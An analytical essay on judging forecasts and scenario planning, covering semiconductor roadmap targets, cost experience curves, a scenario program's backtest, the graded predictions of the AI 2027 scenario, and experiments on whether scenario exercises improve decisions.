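A roadmap is harder to score because people work to make it come true. If the bus maker has its denser battery pack ready in 2032, the roadmap may have predicted the date well, or the company may have met the date because the roadmap led it to start the cell trials in 2027. If the company misses the date, the forecast may have been poor, or the company may have dropped the project for good reasons.

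The chip industry has the best public record to study. Experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States wrote the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), which succeeded the American roadmap of 1992. Its foreword presents it as both a prediction of the main trends over 15 years and "a valid source of guidance" for an industry that wants those trends to continue.

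Several trade publications preserve the targets. AnandTech's *Looking to the Future* reproduces the first American roadmap, and Design & Reuse (2001) and Semiconductor Digest compare the 1999 edition with later developments. Slides by Kahng (2002) contain the long-term table of the 2001 edition. The sizes below are in nanometres (nm), and the speeds are processor clock frequencies in billions of cycles per second (GHz).

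| Published target | What happened |
|---|---|
| First roadmap: 100 nm chips by 2007 | Makers sold chips they labelled 65 nm in 2006 |
| First roadmap: wafers up to 400 mm across by 2007 | Wafers stayed at 300 mm |
| 1999 edition: 2.1 GHz processors in 2001 | Reached in 2001 |
| 1999 edition: 25 nm transistor gates in about 2013 | The 2001 edition moved the date to 2007 |
| 2001 edition: 11.5 GHz in 2010 | Mostly 3 to 4 GHz |
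| 2001 edition: 28.8 GHz in 2016 | Mostly 3 to 4 GHz |

The industry beat the target of 100 nm chips, although size labels no longer matched any measured dimension exactly, but it did not move to 400 mm wafers. The table gives a revised date for transistor gates but no result. The industry met the speed target set two years ahead but fell short by a factor of seven or more on the one set 15 years ahead.

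The 11.5 GHz target for 2010 already allowed for a sharp slowdown in clock speed growth, so careless extrapolation doesn't seem to explain the miss. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* points out that clock speeds had doubled nearly every 18 months from the late 1980s to 2002. At that pace, they would have risen from 2.1 GHz in 2001 to about 134 GHz in 2010. Growth slowed even more than the target allowed for.

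The problem was heat, which rises with both the number of transistors on a chip and their speed. Fred Pollack, an Intel researcher, had shown a well-known chart of the problem in 1999. According to the ITRS's successor, quoted in EDACafe (2020), either frequency or the number of transistors had to level off, and "Frequency was selected as the sacrificial victim." Designers put several processors on each chip instead. In cross-impact terms, the experts had forecast transistor numbers and frequency in separate rows of a table and underestimated how strongly success with one would hold back the other.

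The roadmap's writers have a partial defence. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* observes that the reports label their numbers as targets and mark those for which nobody yet knew a solution. It also finds that the frequency figures became much more pessimistic in the 2007 edition. Readers did not always treat the numbers as targets. For example, the chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* joins measured speeds from 1976 to 1999 to figures for 2001 to 2016 from the roadmap's 2002 update.

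It is hard to tell how much of the progress the roadmap caused, because there is no similar chip industry without a roadmap to compare it with. SemiWiki, an industry site, credits the roadmap with helping equipment makers concentrate on shared milestones. This is plausible, because companies that make lithography machines have to start developing them years before customers need them, but it is an opinion.

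The record rules out the strongest version of the claim, that expert agreement on a target is enough to make it happen. The world's experts agreed on a clock speed of 28.8 GHz, and chips did not reach it. For feature size, the industry's progress at least partly drove the roadmap. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics & Glossary* (2000) revised the tables because the industry was moving so fast, and between the 1999 and 2001 editions the committees brought whole generations of chips forward by about two years. Chip makers may have hurried because the roadmap showed them what their rivals were aiming for, but the dates alone can't establish this.

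### Experts and experience curves

Cost forecasts can be compared more directly, because an expert and a formula can predict the same number. The usual formula is the *experience curve*, in which the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If the rate is 20 per cent and a battery pack costs €100 per kilowatt-hour now, it will cost about €51 (100 × 0.8³) after three doublings, when cumulative production is eight times today's.

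Meng and colleagues (2021) compared formulas of this kind with expert elicitation for six energy technologies. They made forecasts as of various past years and checked them against the costs observed in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, although nearly every method underestimated how far costs would fall. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites this result and adds that experts do especially badly when they estimate the costs of new technologies directly. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, many projections are still too high, especially for solar panels and batteries.

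Formulas need a production history, which new technologies lack. Sievert and colleagues (2024), as described in the geothermal study, instead asked experts about things they are good at judging, namely how complex each component is and how much it has to be adapted to each site. They then used past data to turn the answers into a likely rate of cost reduction. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. This is encouraging, but the test covered only three technologies whose history was already known, and a high overlap can result from a range that is too wide to be useful.

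Forecasting costs with an experience curve also requires a forecast of production, which is difficult. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* finds that projections of how fast such technologies spread often fail, even when the modellers try to be realistic. The analyst also has to decide whose production counts. Suppose the world has made 100 battery cells, one of them of a new chemistry, and then makes seven more of the new kind. Assume a learning rate of 20 per cent, meaning that cost falls by 20 per cent each time production doubles. If the new chemistry learns only from itself, its production has doubled three times and its cost falls by 49 per cent. If it learns equally from all cells, production has grown by 7 per cent and the cost falls by 2 per cent. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that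 makes hydrogen from water, finds such differences between defensible models even when they use the same learning rate.

### Polyscene, from 1 January 2021

Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the coverage of Polyscene, the program that generates scenarios by logical search. They ran it as though the date were 1 January 2021 and compared the results with events up to 1 January 2026.

The main test covered wars among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or at peace, which gives 32,768 combinations. A script worked out the starting relations from one week of machine-coded news and tables of alliances, borders and sanctions. The program could use 65 kinds of event, such as threats, sanctions, massing troops and strikes. Each action had to serve the country that took it, respond to something done to that country, or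 prepare for a later action that did either. With at most five events, the program could reach eight of the 32,768 combinations.

| Pairs at war in the scenario | Did these wars happen? | Was this ever the full picture? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia–Ukraine | Yes | Yes, from February 2022 |
| Iran–Israel | Yes | No |
| Iran–US | Yes | No |
| Iran–Israel, Iran–US | Both | No |
| Iran–Ukraine | No | No |
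| Iran–Ukraine, Iran–US | Only Iran–US | No |
| Russia–US | No | No |
| Iran–US, Russia–US | Only Iran–US | No |

Five of the fifteen pairs go to war in at least one of the program's scenarios. Three of those five actually went to war, and none of the other ten did. Five pairs drawn at random would include all three that went to war only about 2 per cent of the time, so the program did much better than chance.

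Chance is a weak baseline, however. In the starting data, three pairs of countries were already hostile (Iran with Israel, Ukraine and the United States) and four were tense (Russia with Israel, Ukraine and the United States, and China with the United States). All three wars broke out within those seven pairs, so a simple list of them would also have caught every war, with four false alarms. The search improved on that list only by reducing the false alarms to two.

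The last column of the table shows whether any single scenario matches the full set of wars under way at the time, which is a stricter test. Each scenario specifies which pairs of countries are at war and, by implication, which are not. When Iran and Israel exchanged strikes in 2024, Russia and Ukraine were also at war, and no scenario includes both wars. From 22 to 24 June 2025, Russia was at war with Ukraine, and Iran with both Israel and the United States. With a limit of seven events, the program reaches eleven combinations. One includes both the war in Ukraine and the war between Iran and the United States, but none includes all three wars.

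The scenarios' stories matched real events less well than their endings did. In the Ukraine scenario, Russia makes demands and masses troops before it attacks, as it did in reality. But Ukraine appeals to Iran for support, whereas Iran actually supplied Russia with drones. In the scenario where the only war is between Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first, but in 2025 the United States did.

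The second test covered possible interruptions to a manufacturer's supply of parts through the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, the port of Baltimore or the Strait of Hormuz. The scenarios differed in whether the route was closed, whether shipping lines diverted, and whether the manufacturer stopped a production line. The set for each route has three outcomes: closed, diverted, or both.

| Route | What happened by 1 January 2026 | In the set? |
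|---|---|---|
| Suez | Closed and diverted in March 2021, when the *Ever Given* ran aground | Yes, but Abdelwahed and colleagues do not count it, because they had used this event to tune the program |
| Suez | Diverted from December 2023, after attacks on ships in the Red Sea | Yes, but by way of a blockage that the authorities cleared |
| Suez | Diverted and production stopped in January 2024, at Tesla and Volvo among others | No |
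| Baltimore | Closed and diverted in 2024, after a ship hit a bridge | Yes |
| Panama | Diverted in 2024 on one Maersk service, because of drought | Yes, but with the wrong cause and the wrong detour |
| Hormuz | None of the three | – |

A manufacturer would care most about the missed stoppages. The program could not produce them within its event limit because a line could stop only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock. Raising the limit to seven events still left three outcomes for every route.

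These hits are worth very little, because closed, diverted and both cover every combination of the first two conditions except neither. The set was therefore certain to include any disruption that stopped no factory. A reader in 2021 also could not have told from the sets that Baltimore would have trouble and Hormuz would not, since both had the same three outcomes.

Inclusion in a set is a weak test for other reasons too. The program has to leave out the future the organisation already expects, here peace and open routes, which is the most likely one on most dates. It gives no probabilities, so a nearly certain war and a barely possible one count the same. Abdelwahed and colleagues also counted any exchange of strikes as a war, even one lasting two days, while a war in the starting data required at least 280 uses of force by each side in a week.

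Hindsight is also a problem for the conflict test. They used sources and thresholds from before 2021, but they chose the six countries in 2026, when it was already known which countries had fought each other. They fairly present the comparison as an illustration, not an independent test. A real test would be to publish a set now for 2027 to 2031, with countries chosen by somebody else, and compare it afterwards with a simple list of country pairs on bad terms.

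### A scenario graded by its own authors

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* before the events it describes. It tells a single detailed story, with dates and figures, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy, although they considered 2027 only the most likely single year and their median dates were later. They do not run the companies in the story, so if a prediction comes true, it is less likely that they made it happen themselves.

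Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's first year with what happened. For each figure, they estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule.

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
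| Leading company is worth $500 billion by June | Reached by October |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, they put progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so they averaged over categories to keep it from dominating the result. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent.

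A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. Progress on the scenario's central measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, was only 17 per cent of the predicted pace. A defender of the scenario replied that revenue, which shows whether AI is useful in practice, had since overtaken the prediction.

The grade rose during 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note putting the pace at about 75 per cent as of July. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped some old predictions by then, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the two grades don't measure quite the same thing. Their largest numerical error was in predicting public concern about AI, which did not rise in the survey they relied on. They also judged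 the part of the story about China in mid-2026 a miss, since the government had not merged the country's AI projects.

Using a single pace for everything assumes that the world is following the scenario, only faster or slower. That assumption works for revenue but not for the Chinese merger, which may never happen.

Other forecasts of the same figures help show how hard they were to predict. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of forecasts for the year. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81 per cent. The story's forecast was also too high. The respondents underestimated the leading companies' total revenue by about half, while the story's forecast was close.

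In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the story. They based the figure on estimates for Anthropic by the research organisation METR. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their own models had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. That forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. One such result proves little, but the group publishes new probabilities every few months, so there will eventually be enough to check its calibration.

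## Does scenario work improve decisions?

Many scenario planners think scenarios should not be judged by how accurate their forecasts are. Arie de Geus of Shell described the purpose of scenarios as "changing minds, not making plans". By that standard, Shell's January 1973 scenarios may have succeeded if they led managers to make better decisions, even though their highest oil price was far too low.

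Researchers have to test the possible benefits of scenario work separately. After working with scenarios, people might give wider ranges for quantities they are unsure of, be less swayed by the wording of a choice, abandon a failing strategy sooner, or prefer investments that they can change later. Their organisation might then earn more. Evidence for one effect is not evidence for the others, since a manager can give wider ranges and still make the same investment.

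Researchers have rarely tested whether scenario planning improves decisions, considering how common the method is. By 1981, 38 per cent of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it. More than thirty years later, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, could find only three experiments on whether it influences managers' judgement, all of them with students. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, write that most of the literature asserts the method's effectiveness and rarely demonstrates it robustly. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls the many success stories extremely weak evidence because they reveal nothing about the method's limits.

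### Wider ranges

Overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow, so a method that widened them would usually help. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker tested whether scenario exercises do this. MBA students chose their own strategic questions, forecast quantities such as a profit margin or a market share, and gave a range for each that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the true value. They gave wider ranges after a scenario exercise.

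Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found that psychology undergraduates who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. The forecasts covered the next five decades and included the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population.

Phadnis and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the conflict. Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects, and Schoemaker had no control group. Without a control group, we can't tell whether the scenarios caused the students to widen their ranges. They might have done so anyway when they answered the same questions again, perhaps because they guessed the purpose of the exercise.

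Schoemaker attributed the wider ranges to the conjunction fallacy. A detailed story makes an extreme outcome seem more likely, so people widen their ranges to include it. If he is right, the method corrects one error of judgement with another, and the two may not be equal in size. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) doubt this explanation in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*. Their similar experiment did not reproduce Schoemaker's result, and they count the work of Phadnis and colleagues as another failure to do so. That work is weaker evidence because it measured how sure people were of a recommendation, not the width of their ranges.

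In a 2025 experiment, Derbyshire and colleagues found that asking people for "surprising" values stretches their thinking more than asking for "plausible" ones. They paid 264 graduates to spend about 20 minutes online. The graduates studied diagrams of the forces behind COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom, saw a recent figure for each, and gave a high and a low value for a date 6 to 12 months later. For house prices, the gap between the two values averaged about £193,000 when the instructions asked for "surprising" values, £91,000 for "plausible" and £76,000 for "probable".

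The table gives *effect sizes*, each of which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Wordings compared | House prices | COVID-19 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| "Surprising" and "probable" | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| "Surprising" and "plausible" | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| "Plausible" and "probable" | 0.27 | 0.19 |

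The results for deaths are shaky. In one of the "surprising" groups, the average gap was about 40,000 deaths a month, compared with a recent figure of 2,989, and the answers varied so much that a few enormous guesses must account for most of that average. The experiment measured how wide the ranges were but did not check whether they contained the later figures. Every participant saw a diagram, so the result shows the effect of the question's wording, not of doing a scenario exercise.

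### Framing and old habits

*Framing bias* is the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are worded. The bus maker's board might approve a plan that "keeps 60 of 100 jobs" and reject one that "cuts 40". In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found that scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional strategic planning tools did. Comparing it with other tools is a stricter test than comparing it with nothing, because any structured exercise might help a little. But according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people may rate a decision highly because they worked hard on it.

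Managers also tend to stay with a strategy that used to work. In a 2000 study, Audia and colleagues gave two groups the same task, but showed one group data in which the organisation had done well in the past and the other data in which it had done badly. People who were shown the good record failed to see the need for a new strategy.

A flex point in a roadmap is useful only if managers change course when they see the warning sign. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) tested whether scenarios help people do this, using a strategy game of several rounds in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Scenario analysis made players more likely to switch to a strategy that suited the new conditions. It worked indirectly, by building belief in a new strategy, and its effect depended on the players' earlier performance.

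This is probably the best laboratory evidence for the practitioners' claim, since it measures what people did and not what they thought of the exercise. However, the game was designed to reward change. A company can also lose money by abandoning a sound plan, and a technique that encourages belief in a new strategy might make that more likely. A second version of the game, in which the old strategy remained the best, would show whether scenarios make players better at judging when to change or only more willing to change.

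### Experts judging real investments

Phadnis and colleagues wrote four scenarios for American freight transport and tested them on practitioners in workshops at a state transport department, a seaport and a federal agency. Each host wanted advice on real investments, such as highways, ports and rail lines, for the next 30 years. The participants included owners of haulage firms, transport executives and government planners.

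1. Some days before the workshop, each expert gave a recommendation on every investment and stated how sure he or she was.
2. The researchers assigned the experts to scenarios at random, while keeping a similar mix of occupations in each group. Each group of 10 to 15 read and discussed one scenario.
3. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments according to their usefulness in that scenario, vetoed between one and three as wasteful, and then answered the original questions again.
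4. After lunch, everybody saw all the scenarios and heard how the other groups had voted. They then answered the questions once more.

Average confidence hardly changed. At the seaport it was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after it. But the experts changed their recommendation, their confidence or both in 55 per cent of cases at the state department and 70 per cent at the seaport. Some of these changes are probably noise, because people rarely answer the same question identically twice. The seaport's experts also rated their confidence on seven levels instead of four, which registers smaller changes. A control group would have shown how much of the change was noise, but there was none because the hosts wanted every expert's considered advice.

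The direction of the changes is more informative. After a single scenario, 47 per cent of the changed judgements at the seaport had become more favourable to the investment. The figure was 63 per cent (39 of 62) for investments that the expert's group had voted useful in its scenario, and 31 per cent (22 of 70) for those it had voted wasteful. Noise alone would not produce this difference. However, the test is partly circular, because the experts had just voted on the same investments in front of their colleagues and may have wanted to be consistent.

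If the effect is real, it is a reason for caution as well as encouragement. Reading one scenario led experts to favour whatever suited it, whether or not the scenario was likely. A consultant who presented only one future could therefore steer a client's investments.

The experts who were most confident beforehand changed their judgements least. They altered about 36 per cent of them, compared with roughly 70 per cent for the rest at the state department. Part of this gap comes from the scale, since someone already certain cannot become more certain. The result is still awkward for a method meant to reduce managers' overconfidence.

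At the federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ocean ports.

| Option | Before the workshop | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Carry out specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4: Set money aside for the type of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

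This shift is the clearest sign that scenarios change choices, and it is large enough to matter in a budget. But the questionnaire identified the more flexible options, so the experts could guess what the day's work on uncertainty was meant to teach them. The statistical test treated the 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13 of them and had spent the day in discussion with the others. Flexible options are also not always better. The bus maker's pilot was the best option when the good scenario had a probability of 0.42, but at 0.70 building the production line was best.

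### From choices to profits

Good decisions do not always produce good results. At a probability of 0.42, the pilot is the better choice, but a rival that built the production line at once would still earn twice as much in 42 cases out of 100. In those cases, anyone who judged by results would wrongly conclude that the rival had made the better decision.

Comparing many companies averages out luck but not the other differences between them. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that scenario use was associated with higher profits and returns on capital in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting. Phadnis and colleagues object that stronger firms may be more likely to practise scenario planning. Good management could also lead to both scenarios and profits. Suppose that scenarios have no effect and that 200 firms look like this.

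| | Firms using scenarios | Firms not using them | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run firms | 60 | 40 | 12% |
| Badly run firms | 20 | 80 | 6% |
| Average return | 10.5% | 8.0% | |

Firms that use scenarios earn 2.5 percentage points more, and a survey that did not measure the quality of management would make the scenarios look responsible, even if better management explained the difference. Recording scenario use first and profits several years later would rule out the possibility that the later profits paid for the scenarios. Management quality could still explain the difference, because a well-run firm tends to stay well run. Scenario users also differ from other firms in visible ways. According to the European Environment Agency's review, they are mostly large companies in capital-intensive industries that plan more than ten years ahead.

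In their 2009 review, RAND researchers identified the study by Phelps and colleagues as the only one that concretely measured the effect on an organisation's performance. They found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims often made about scenarios, but they were more positive about learning. For example, managers and stakeholders of a Californian water agency came to understand the challenges of climate change better during a series of workshops and changed their views on how to respond. The later experiments with students and freight experts did not track any organisation's results, so they do not change the review's finding on performance.

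Case studies suggest why a scenario exercise might not affect results. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Wade and colleagues of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Most companies gave little detail on how they built or used the scenarios, and only some could point to concrete changes in investment, business models or risk management. Wade and colleagues call this "box-ticking".

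Chermack and colleagues also describe a case from NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre linked NASA with commercial and international partners. At a retreat in 2006 the leaders rejected the scenarios, partly because many of them thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and wrote their own around familiar destinations. Companies have since flown NASA's astronauts into orbit. The centre later took up the idea of linking partners, and González and Heracleous, who studied the case, credit the scenario process with starting this change. Their study's lead researcher had spent more than three decades at NASA, and so had access to the discussions but not an outsider's view. NASA was also turning to commercial partners in those years, so the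 centre might have changed course without the scenarios.

This kind of resistance may be partly predictable. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and concludes that interviewing participants beforehand can indicate how receptive an organisation will be. It attributes failure to inertia, in which managers prop up a failing strategy, put off the dilemma or pass the responsibility to others. It is sensible for a consultant to screen clients this way, but doing so would also raise the success rate without improving the method.

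Despite this record, Chermack and colleagues write of scenario planning's "proven advantages" for strategy, learning and decisions. They include Schoemaker and Phadnis, two of the few people who have run experiments on the subject. To support this claim, they cite Schoemaker's 1993 article, whose finding later experiments did not reproduce, and a 2023 review of reviews by Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette, which can be no stronger than the original studies. Schoemaker called the evidence "anecdotal" in 2004, and "promising" would be fairer than "proven" today.

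### A trial of cross-impact methods

None of these experiments was designed to test cross-impact analysis. Derbyshire and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there were 23 distinct approaches to creating scenarios and that few had been tested for effectiveness. Results for one approach do not necessarily apply to another. For instance, a program that goes through every combination of states does not depend on whether participants take "plausible" to mean "probable". But people would probably still move towards whichever of the program's scenarios they read, as the freight experts did, so a badly chosen scenario could be as persuasive as a good one.

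A trial that randomly assigned teams to four groups could show the bus maker whether the matrix and the program add anything to an ordinary workshop.

| Group | What the teams do |
|---|---|
| Discussion only | Discuss the decision without scenarios |
| Plain workshop | Cross two uncertainties and write four scenarios |
| Matrix only | Fill in a cross-impact matrix, then write scenarios by discussion |
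| Matrix and program | Fill in the same matrix and receive the scenarios that the program calculates from it |

Comparing the "plain workshop" and "matrix only" groups would measure the benefit of judging factors in pairs, and comparing "matrix only" with "matrix and program" would measure the benefit of the calculation. All the groups should have equal time, since a longer exercise might help on its own. At the pace of Lyly's students, seven factors with two states each would take about three hours to score, so one day would be enough. The trial would also have to fix the number of scenarios and the role of decision makers. Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* names both as possible reasons an exercise fails.

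The teams would choose whether to build, run a pilot or wait in an invented market. The researchers would write the rules that link the market's factors and give the teams a file of reports from which they could infer some of those links. A computer could then run each choice through thousands of futures and score it by its average payoff, which removes the luck of a single outcome. In some versions of the market, the company's existing plan should be the best one, so that teams gain nothing by changing it for its own sake. Some versions should also include effects that involve three factors at once, because a market built only from pairs would match the cross-impact teams' matrix exactly and so favour them.

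Members of a team influence one another, so five people in one team provide less evidence than five people working alone. If each member gives a private recommendation at the end, the number of people needed in each group is about

15.7 / d² × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here d is the effect size that the trial should be able to detect, m is the team size and r is the correlation between two teammates' answers. The constant 15.7 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of significance. For a medium effect of 0.5, teams of five and a correlation of 0.2, each group needs 113 people, which rounds up to 23 teams, so the four groups need 460 people in total. For an effect of 0.3, about the size of the effect that the word "surprising" had on estimates of deaths, they need 1,260. Derbyshire and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a trial of a full exercise would take several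 hundred motivated and knowledgeable people over several days, which helps to explain why researchers test small parts of the method on volunteers instead.

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg argued in 1977 that simplified laboratory conditions remove the complexity that determines how organisations behave. An experiment set in an invented market has no rival departments or directors bound by earlier promises. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that no single experiment can capture a whole scenario process, but they compare such experiments to medical research, where treatments are tested separately even if doctors expect a combination to work best. They want case studies to suggest how scenarios change an organisation and experiments to test parts of that explanation.

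A field trial could answer more of Mintzberg's objection. The bus maker cannot run one because it has only one roadmap, but a ministry that pays for roadmaps in 40 organisations could randomly assign 20 to a cross-impact workshop this year and 20 to a plain one. Three years later, it could compare how many warning signs each organisation had acted on in time and how much each had spent on projects it then cancelled. With 20 organisations in each group, the trial would reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so several ministries would have to pool their results to detect a smaller one.
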